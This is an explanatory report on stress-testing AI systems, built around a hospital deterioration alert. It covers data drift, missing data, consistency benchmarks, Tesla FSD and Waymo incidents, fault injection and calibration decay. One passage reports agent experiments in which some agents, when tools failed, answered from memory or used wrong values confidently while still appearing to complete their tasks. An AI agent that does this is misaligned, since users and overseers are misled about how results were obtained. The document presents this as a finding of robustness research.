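In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models to predict death in hospital after surgery, using records from 2014 to 2019 at one German university hospital. They then tested the models on data from the months just before the first wave of COVID-19 and from the wave itself.

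| | January–March 2020 | April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical cases | 4,802 | 2,251 |
| Deaths | 49 (1.0%) | 22 (1.0%) |
| Mean AUROC | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mean AUPR | 0.22 | 0.07 |

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A model that guessed at random would have an AUPR of about 0.01 here, because about 1% of patients died. The fall in AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07 means the models produced many more false alarms for each death they correctly predicted, which is hard to tell from the modest fall in AUROC.

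The death rate did not change, so a hospital that monitored only deaths would have noticed nothing. Some of the inputs changed, however; obstetric cases, for example, rose from 19% to 25% of the total. The relation between inputs and deaths may also have changed, and the study cannot show how much each change contributed.

The result is less certain than the researchers' very small *p*-values suggest. Those values come from comparing many models on the same patients, so they show that the models got worse together, but not that performance would fall by the same amount with another two months of patients. With only 22 deaths, a single model with an AUROC of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.97, using a standard approximation.

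Kagerbauer and colleagues also trained 380 models with precautions against drift. They gave recent data more weight, trained on only the last six months before 2020, or rescaled the numerical inputs. None of these prevented the decline.

A test at another site exposes the alert to different patients, machines and habits at once. The testers should run the released version on the other hospital's data feed, without first tidying the data to match the original hospital's. Developers sometimes train a model on data from several hospitals and test it on another that they left out. This is a good check of their method, but the model they release is usually a different one, trained on data from all the hospitals.

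If the alert does badly at the second hospital, the testers should find out why before they blame the model. The hospital may report a blood test in different units, which a programmer can correct in an afternoon. Or fewer of its patients may deteriorate, in which case recalibration might be enough. If the alert does well there, that doesn't show it will work at other hospitals. A company that has tested at five hospitals should report each hospital's result separately, because a pooled figure can hide a failure at one of them.

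### Separate results for each group

Kore and colleagues show that an average performance score can miss a change in the data. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, Canada, and a model used to detect 14 conditions. The average AUROC across the conditions hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, although a statistical comparison of the images and the model's outputs detected a shift.

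They then created shifts of their own by increasing the share of test patients from one hospital site. The overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions changed more. An average over 14 conditions can stay the same while the model gets better at finding one condition and worse at finding another.

The hospital's testers can use the same technique. If they want to know how the alert would perform with twice as many frail patients, they can draw a test set with twice as many. This simulates covariate shift with little effort, but only for kinds of patient already in the records.

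The testers should choose the groups beforehand, for example by ward, age, sex and time since admission. They also need enough deteriorations in each group. If they look at 20 groups in which the alert works equally well, about one will probably look unusual at the 95% level by chance. A bad result in one group is therefore a reason to test that group again on new patients, even if the average passed.

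### Degrading inputs in steps

Data from a later period or another hospital covers only the conditions that occurred there. To find out how poor the inputs can get before the alert fails, testers have to worsen them on purpose, one step at a time, and run the alert on the same patients' data at every step. They could delay laboratory results by two, four and eight hours, or add increasingly large errors to oxygen readings to imitate a loose finger clip.

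The form of degradation depends on the type of data. Tamponi and colleagues list noise, blur and weather effects for images, and changes to characters, words or whole sentences for text. Before the hospital starts using referral letters again, the testers could add typing errors to them, replace drug names with common abbreviations, and reorder the paragraphs. They would have to check that each altered letter keeps its medical meaning, because a change in meaning would justify a change in the alert's estimate.

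The steps should be in units that someone can measure in real use. For example, a delay should be recorded as "four hours late", which someone can compare with the laboratory's logs, rather than as "severity level 3".

### Why random gaps can give false comfort

The easiest way to test with a fifth of the laboratory values missing is to delete each value independently with a probability of 20%. Statisticians call such values missing completely at random. Real values seldom go missing this way. A lost blood sample removes every result that depended on it, and a busy night shift leaves more values missing for new patients than for those tested yesterday.

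Suppose the alert flags 100 deteriorating patients when it has all their results. Each patient has two abnormal results from the same blood sample, and the alert needs at least one of them to flag the patient. If testers delete each value independently with a probability of 20%, a patient has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of losing both, so the alert misses about 4 of the 100. If whole samples go missing for a fifth of patients, it misses about 20.

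| How the gaps arise | Share of all values missing | Patients still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deletion of each value | 20% | 96 of 100 |
| Whole samples lost for a random fifth of patients | 20% | 80 of 100 |
| Whole samples lost for 40% of deteriorating patients and about 19% of others | 20% | 60 of 100 |

After any of the three tests, the testers could accurately report that they removed a fifth of the values. The last pattern could easily occur if new patients deteriorate more often and have had fewer blood tests. In that pattern, 20% of values are still missing overall because only 5% of ward patients deteriorate.

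The testers can copy real gaps instead. For each patient in the test, they find another patient from one of last winter's bad nights, on a similar ward and at a similar time after admission, and delete from the test patient's record whichever values the other patient lacked. This preserves which values were missing together and how the gaps related to the ward and the time after admission.

Copying cannot reproduce gaps that depend on the missing value itself. For example, an automatic cuff may fail to give a reading because a patient's blood pressure is too low, and nobody knows what the reading would have been. To see how much damage such gaps could do, the testers can delete the lowest blood pressure readings.

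A missing value can also be informative. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so a model may learn that patients without a result tend to be healthier. Kagerbauer and colleagues therefore gave their models an extra yes-or-no input for each variable with gaps, recording whether the value was present. Late results are a particular problem because the doctor was worried enough to order the test, but the input records the value as missing, which the model may treat as a sign of better health. The testers should check whether the alert can distinguish a test that nobody ordered from a result that has not arrived.

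The pattern of missing data can also change. In the German data, 24% of the patients used for training had no result for a standard blood-clotting test, compared with 13% during the first wave. Kagerbauer and colleagues used software that replaced each missing number with the average, which makes a very sick patient look ordinary on that measure. A hospital that starts to order more or fewer tests therefore changes the model's inputs even if its patients stay the same.

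### Reading a curve of performance against severity

Suppose the testers add three more levels of missing laboratory values to their earlier test of version 3.2, and separate out the patients who had been in hospital for less than a day.

| Values missing | All patients (200) | In hospital for a day or more (160) | New patients (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 (86%) | 140 (88%) | 32 (80%) |
| 10% | 168 (84%) | 139 (87%) | 29 (73%) |
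| 20% | 158 (79%) | 136 (85%) | 22 (55%) |
| 30% | 144 (72%) | 132 (83%) | 12 (30%) |
| 50% | 118 (59%) | 112 (70%) | 6 (15%) |

For all patients together, the curve slopes down gently and crosses the 80% pass mark just before a fifth of the values are missing. For patients who have been in hospital for a day or more, the alert passes even with 30% missing. Nearly all the shortfall is among new patients, for whom sensitivity falls from 73% to 30% between the second level and the fourth. The figure of 55% is based on only 40 deteriorations, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 40% to 69%, but all of it is below 80%. A manager who saw only the combined curve might reasonably conclude that the alert is slightly too weak, and miss the difference between the two groups.

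The hospital could respond by having nurses check new patients more often on nights when results are late, and keep using the alert for everyone else. It would not have known to do this from the average alone.

A sudden drop in performance matters more than a gradual decline, because it means a slight worsening of conditions can make an acceptable system useless. If testers find a sudden drop between two test levels, they should add levels in between to locate it.

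Averaging over the levels loses this information. The five figures for all patients average 76%, but so would those of another alert that found 78, 77, 76, 75 and 74% of deteriorations at the same levels. Suppose 70% of nights have no missing values, 20% have a tenth missing, 8% have a fifth missing and 2% have 30% missing. The first alert would then find about 85% of deteriorations over the year, and the second about 78%. The second would still be the better choice for a hospital whose laboratory often breaks down.

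The testers should also plot false alarms. An alert that flags every patient with missing results would become more sensitive as more results went missing, but its false alarms would soon lead nurses to ignore it.

### From corrupted photographs to Humanity's First Exam

The best-known public benchmarks for this kind of test date from an earlier generation of models. ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital noise, to a standard collection of photographs at five severities. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) instead uses differences that occur in real data, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Testers can still copy both designs, but the familiar scores come mostly from image classifiers of around that time and are a poor guide to how today's general-purpose models perform.

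Those models now answer most easy questions correctly, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do so every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

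The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times. If a model answers correctly in *c* of the six runs, the probability that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. They multiplied this probability across the four questions in a family, so a model needs 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose it makes one mistake in the 24 runs for a family. Its accuracy on a single try is 23/24, or 96%. But for the question with the mistake, the probability is 5/15, so its consistency score for the whole family is only 33%.

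The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The table gives results for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, maths and rule-following | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
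| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen's overall consistency of 69% also hides a failing group, since the model scored 93% on maths and rule-following but 48% on vision. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

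The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these scores do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. On a single try, the best models did better than individual people, who answered 91% of the original questions correctly. The researchers did not measure whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row.

People did best on vision questions, where the models did worst, though the two comparisons used somewhat different sets of questions. Grading degraded images by eye can therefore be misleading, because a picture that looks only slightly blurred to the tester may be much harder for the model.

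Based on the exam, the testers could add a step to their repeated runs on the hospital's letters with little extra work. They could reword each letter in a few ways that don't change its meaning and report how often the language model extracts the right illnesses from every version.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles poor inputs on public roads. FSD steers and brakes a car while a human driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to move away from radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras.

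NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

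A test of such a system must measure, at each density of fog, how far ahead the car can detect another vehicle and whether the software warns the driver that its view is poor. The dangerous densities are those at which the car no longer detects vehicles far enough ahead but the software does not yet warn the driver. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that first detects a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead will reach it in two seconds unless it brakes. Whether a driver can take over in that time needs a separate test.

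Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation that October and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

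The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for much of what a graded test would produce. Tesla must state the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with physical measures of severity such as visibility range. For each relevant test, Tesla must give the start and end dates and summarize the findings. NHTSA was also reviewing six more incidents and still described the defect as "alleged".

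The nine crashes cannot be turned into a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven on FSD in poor visibility. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Still, the crashes are evidence against any claim that FSD works without limits. NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or on the road.

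### Whether success under one shift predicts success under another

In principle, robustness to one kind of change should carry over only to a limited extent to another. A model that had learned P(*Y*|*X*) perfectly would stay accurate under any change in the mix of patients, since its risk estimate for each set of readings would still be right, but it would fail under concept drift, because the relationship it had learned would no longer hold. Testing a model on older patients therefore provides almost no evidence about how it would perform once patients start taking a new drug.

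Robustness to one shift also carries over only weakly to other shifts of the same general kind. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The German surgical models did very well on later data, from January to March 2020, but worse on data from the next two months.

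*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller and colleagues, reports that for many shifts, the models that were more accurate on ordinary data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the relation was nearly linear. A hospital choosing between alert products can therefore often expect the one that does better under normal conditions to do better under changed conditions too. But the top-ranked product can still fall below the pass mark. The relation was also weaker for some data, including the WILDS tissue slides from new hospitals.

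Humanity's First Exam tested much smaller changes, but a result on one question was still a poor guide to results on similar ones. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of their four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total, so a tester who had tried only those would have thought the task was nearly solved.

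Improvements on one kind of task may not carry over to others either. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose by 42 percentage points on maths and rule-following but only three on vision. A company that fixes one weakness should not assume it has fixed the others. It also should not assume that defences against attack will still work when conditions change. Jiang and colleagues recommend OODRobustBench, a benchmark that tests whether models trained to resist attacks still resist them when the data and the type of attack change.

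The hospital therefore needs to test the alert under each change in conditions it cares about, both separately and together. The nights when the laboratory is slowest may also be the nights when the wards have the most frail patients, and the alert might still work with either problem alone but fail with both. The hospital could check this by replaying the worst week of last winter through a copy of the alert, entering each laboratory result only at the minute it actually arrived.

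## Testing for failed components and human takeover

A replay of last winter's worst week includes late laboratory results, but it won't show what happens when results stop altogether unless they stopped that week. Testers can find out through fault injection, in which they deliberately stop, delay or corrupt one part of the system, within agreed limits, and observe whether the whole system fails safely. For the hospital's alert, failing safely means that nurses soon learn they can't rely on it and go back to checking patients themselves.

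Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for testers to wait for them to happen on their own, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between AI agents.

### Cutting the laboratory feed

To find out what would happen if the laboratory feed stopped at 2 a.m., the testers first define normal behaviour in numbers. For example, the alert updates every estimate hourly, and at least 95% of patients have a blood result from the past day. The testers should measure several ordinary nights, because normal behaviour varies. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) also ran their fault-injection software with every fault switched off, to check that the software did not disturb the system.

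Next, the testers choose the fault and how long it lasts. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads about open-source tools for AI agents. In that mix, 91% of faults were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed the cause. People are more likely to report persistent faults, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail. The hospital can use its own outage logs, but should add short interruptions that nobody would have reported.

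The testers then limit who can be affected. They pick one ward of 30 patients and connect its screens to a copy of the alert. The real alert keeps its data feed, and a doctor watches it and can step in if it flags a patient. One named person can stop the test at any time.

Engineers usually inject the fault by putting a small program between the system and the part meant to fail. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), such a program handles each request by randomly passing on the real reply, altering it or returning an error. To simulate a lost feed, the program only has to block everything.

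The hospital agreed beforehand that somebody must notice within 15 minutes and that nurses must have checked every patient within 90. The test goes like this:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The testers cut the copy's feed | 0 |
| 02:40 | A nurse notices that the blood results are old | 40 |
| 02:55 | Two nurses begin checking patients by hand | 55 |
| 04:00 | The testers reconnect the feed | 120 |
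| 04:10 | The nurses finish the last check | 130 |
| 04:35 | The copy has processed the backlog and works normally | 155 |

The ward missed both limits. The checks alone took 75 minutes, so even if a nurse had noticed the fault at 02:15, the ward would have had to start them at once to meet the 90-minute limit. A report that the alert "recovered within 35 minutes of reconnection" would be true but would omit the 130 minutes when some patients had neither an up-to-date estimate nor a nurse's check.

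Restoring the system is part of the test, because recovery can cause new problems. The testers should confirm that the delayed results went into the right records in the right order, and that the alert did not send a night's worth of old warnings at once.

### Slow services and replaced models

A slow service can do more harm than one that has stopped, because software usually detects a refused connection immediately but may wait a long time for a late reply. Before the hospital turns the referral letters back on, the testers can slow down the outside language model that reads them. If 120 letters arrive each hour and the alert processes them one at a time, an hour's letters take 20 minutes at 10 seconds each. At 20 seconds each they take 40 minutes, and the alert still keeps up. At 40 seconds each they take 80 minutes, so the backlog grows by 20 minutes of work every hour, a problem the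 testers would miss if they tried only the 20-second delay.

When faults are random, the testers must also say what the fault rate applies to. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses fault rates of up to 50% for each step that calls a tool. At 20%, a task with five such steps has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one fault.

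The supplier might also replace the language model with a newer one. The service would keep answering promptly, with no error message, but it might read some letters differently. To test for this, engineers can connect the copy to a different model without telling the people who monitor the alert, and see whether anyone notices. Those people could detect the change by sending the model a fixed set of letters every night that the old model always read correctly. If the new model misreads 5% of such letters, it has a 40% chance of making at least one error on a set of 10, and a 92% chance on a set of 50.

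A supplier can also change the form of its replies without changing their meaning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with reordered fields, renamed parameters and new date formats. In the hospital, a switch from day-first to month-first dates could make an old illness look recent. Finally, the testers should run the alert with no language model, because the supplier may withdraw the model or go out of business.

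### Agents whose tools return errors

An AI agent depends on its tools as the alert depends on the laboratory, but the agent can choose what to do when a tool fails. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Each faulty run had one injected fault. In some runs the tool returned an error, and in others it returned a wrong but plausible value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

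| Fault | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Agent ended in the same state as in a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The agents noticed most errors but missed about four in ten of the wrong values. An instruction to check every result made no difference, though Kraishan tried it on only one pair of models. The last column shows why testers need several fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly did damage by this measure. The measure also leaves out what the agent tells its user, so an agent that read out a wrong balance could still count as having recovered. None of the six models tested is among today's strongest,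 so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current agents, but the same test would work on them.

Completion rates can be just as misleading. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, agents finished between 88% and 97% of their tasks under faults, depending on the model and software, but the average quality score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although both came from the same family. Some agents skipped the tools and answered from memory, including one that converted units this way and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Answering from memory may be harmless when converting miles, but not when reporting a patient's potassium level.

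A tool can also report success when it has done nothing. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made an airline's booking tool confirm changes that it had not made. They argue that testers should record whether the agent could have known about the fault. Across all their faults, the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it in 44 runs. In 27 of these, the agent first used the information before the evidence appeared, so its mistake was failing to check. In the other 17, it already had the evidence and still went wrong, which calls for a different fix. The hospital's messaging service could fail in the same way by reporting a message as delivered when the nurse's phone is off. Detecting this would require the nurse to reply to the alert.

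Testers need to repeat exactly the same failure to confirm a fix. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the real replies of an agent's tools, then replays them with one of 12 faults added, both before and after the fix. The best of the five agents tested passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong value.

Rabanser and colleagues summarise such results by dividing accuracy under faults by normal accuracy and capping the ratio at 1. This score is relative, so testers should report the normal accuracy beside it.

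### Drills of human takeover

In many safety plans, the last step is for a person to take over. Buscemi and colleagues classify this as a control, not a test. The hospital's control might be a phone number on the wall, and the hospital would need to run a drill to find out whether anyone answers when staff call it.

A drill should use the staff who would really be on duty, without telling them exactly when it will happen. If the nurses expect the feed to fail at 2 a.m., the test won't show whether they would have noticed on their own. The testers should try both a blank screen and a quieter failure, such as yesterday's results reappearing with today's date. They should also include new nurses, who may never have worked without the alert.

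A drill with one failure can't show whether staff would cope with hundreds at once. Suppose a company has 20 operators who help its machines remotely, and each can answer two requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, they keep up. At 50, the fallback fails even though the operators work as well as before, because the queue grows by 10 requests a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an operator.

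### San Francisco's power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported when the trouble began in a filing to the state regulator. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the emergency services, gives the city's account.

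| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some lights are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks other crews |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
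| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of driverless-car problems than at any other time that day |

The cars mostly handled dark traffic signals correctly. They crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Human confirmation failed because too many cars requested it at once. Waymo said it had set up these requests as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the failure.

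Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, and Waymo pointed out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so 1,593 is not a count of stranded cars, though some official summaries treat it as one. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

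The emergency services' own fallback, a Waymo hotline, also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. A timed drill of the hotline after that might have exposed the problem six months before the power cut.

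Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that some experts suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo blamed the volume of requests in its filing. Waymo called the event a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, disagreed, telling reporters that California "loses power all the time".

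Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests, and a way to alert its cars when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. Both are sensible, but Waymo's account includes no test date or result for either. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, some of them in the Philippines, but does not say how many were on duty that evening.

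The city wants regulators to require tabletop drills and on-road drills where local agencies ask for them, with requirements that increase as the fleet grows. Later events support its case. After gridlock on 4 July 2026, the mayor wrote that the manual overrides for emergency crews reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither event shows that the fixes for dark signals failed, since each had a different cause.

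### Testing a copy and testing the live system

The testers can use a copy of the system to try faults that would be too dangerous on the wards, such as swapping two patients' blood results, and repeat them as often as they like. Iannillo and colleagues recommend their software only for such test environments, and it labels every injected reply so that nobody mistakes it for a real one in the logs. But a copy usually has less traffic than the live system and may not share all its connections. For example, the copy's messages might go through a test server that never gets busy, or the live backup server might have an expired password that the copy lacks.

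A live test includes the real traffic, connections and staff, but the testers have to keep it mild. They'll probably choose a quiet hour, with extra nurses on hand, so a pass is weak evidence that the system would cope on a bad night in January. They also can't feed false blood results to the live alert, because a doctor might act on them.

The hospital should therefore test severe faults on the copy first and then run a short, supervised outage on the live system. If the alert for a lost feed takes one minute on the copy and ten on the live system, the copy fails to reproduce some part of the live system, and the testers should find out which part before they trust the copy's other results.

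Neither kind of test can safely recreate an earthquake that cuts off the laboratory, the phones and half the night staff at once. Staff can talk through such an event and may discover that two departments are counting on the same spare generator, but they won't learn how long a caller would wait on hold.

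## How quickly a test result goes out of date

Suppose the hospital finishes testing version 3.2 in March and accepts the results. By September, the wards, the rented language model and the attackers may have changed, even if the alert's own software has not. Most of the evidence on how quickly results go out of date concerns changing data. Researchers have begun to measure how often hosted models change, but one of the clearest recent examples of changing attackers comes from outside AI.

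### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. During that time nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds or purpose. System A closely resembles the hospital's alert, since it estimates each inpatient's risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. System B estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

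| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, first six months | AUROC afterwards | Slope before use | Slope, first six months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The slope in the table is the calibration slope, the value of *b* that best fits

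log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the model's estimate.

A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, so high risks come out too high and low risks too low.

Suppose a model has System A's later slope of 0.71 but is still right about patients at average risk, which was about 9% in System A. If the hospital sets its alert threshold at 30%, a patient whose estimate has just reached the threshold has a true risk of about 22%. True risk reaches 30% only when the estimate is about 44%, so nurses receive messages about patients with estimates between 30% and 44%, even though their true risk is below the threshold. A patient with an estimate of 3% has a true risk of about 4%, which matters if staff check low-risk patients less often.

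System A's calibration intercept, which should be 0, had also fallen, from 0.02 to −0.36. If Kopanitsa calculated this in the usual way, with the slope held at 1, the model was overstating the odds of intensive care by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

A yearly check of AUROC alone would have missed most of this. With a pass mark of 0.75, System A would have passed at 0.78, and nobody would have learned that its estimates near the threshold were wrong. Checking AUROC sooner would not have helped much. In the first six months it was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.82, so the fall could have been due to chance. Over the same period, the interval for the slope, 0.82 to 0.94, already excluded 1. In the first three months alone, Kopanitsa found that the slope had fallen by an average of 0.08 across the four systems and AUROC by 0.01.

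System D is an exception. Its AUROC fell by 0.07, the most of any system, while its calibration slope stayed closest to 1. A hospital that checked only calibration would have underestimated that decline.

Some of the early fall may be a one-off drop from moving to live use rather than ageing, because the developers validated the systems on historical data. System A's further fall from 0.88 to 0.71 is better evidence of ageing, because both figures come from live use. The systems may also have affected their own scores, because early treatment of flagged patients can make correct warnings look like overstated risks. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but does not model it.

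### Missing data mattered more than different patients

Kopanitsa found that the decline in models tracked missing and late data much more closely than patient demographics, which had only weak, inconsistent links with the calibration slope. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The figure was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for demographics, though the demographics figure could easily be zero. Missing inputs were clearly linked to the slope in all four systems, and late data in three. In System D, the strongest link was with changes in which inputs were available.

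Systems A and B were increasingly missing recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and parts of the record that staff had not yet filled in. The hospital's alert relies on these inputs. A hospital that planned to retest only when its mix of patients changed could have monitored System A for two years without finding a reason to retest.

The study covers only four systems in one organisation, so its rates of decline may not apply elsewhere. Because Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a new records system arrived halfway through. The study also shows only association. Each system supplied at most about two dozen monthly measurements, and two things that both drift over two years will tend to correlate even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's combined model allowed for the passage of time, which reduces this problem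 but does not remove it. However, other researchers have also found that calibration can fail while AUROC still looks good.

### Models that lasted longer

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency patients would need admission, using 2016 and 2017 records from one hospital in Perth, Australia. They then ran it unchanged on data from every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC over those six years was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the training data.

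The original test result remained a reliable guide to the model's ranking for years, but the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.012 to 0.047. A bed manager who added up the predicted probabilities to plan for the day would have been wrong by about 7.4 beds on average, compared with almost none in the training data. Part of that increase would probably have appeared on any new data, since models do best on the cases they learned from. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022 rather than building up steadily, and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

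Williams and colleagues also tried retraining the model every three months and every six months. Both schedules improved it, and they found no difference between the two, so an extra three months between retrainings seems to have mattered little at that hospital.

The direction of the error can also vary. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a model that was never retrained had a calibration intercept of 0.321, compared with 0.034 for one retrained every week. A positive intercept usually means that a model understates risk, the opposite of System A's error. A hospital therefore can't correct for a model's age by assuming that an old model overstates risk.

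Similar models can also go out of date at very different speeds. *Emerging algorithmic bias* covers three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023, using the same rule to decide when each needed recalibration. The model that predicted deaths needed it twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmission six times. The deaths model did not trigger the rule for at least five years after 2018, while the readmission model triggered it twice in 2014 alone. However, recalibration did not restore the deaths model's accuracy.

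Reports of stable performance are rare, partly because few studies run long enough to show it. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found few studies that tracked a model beyond 12 months, and reported that declining calibration over 12 to 36 months appeared common. The review cites one study that followed patients for about three years and reported stable calibration slopes, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model was retested after three years. Stable models may also be under-reported because they give researchers less to write about.

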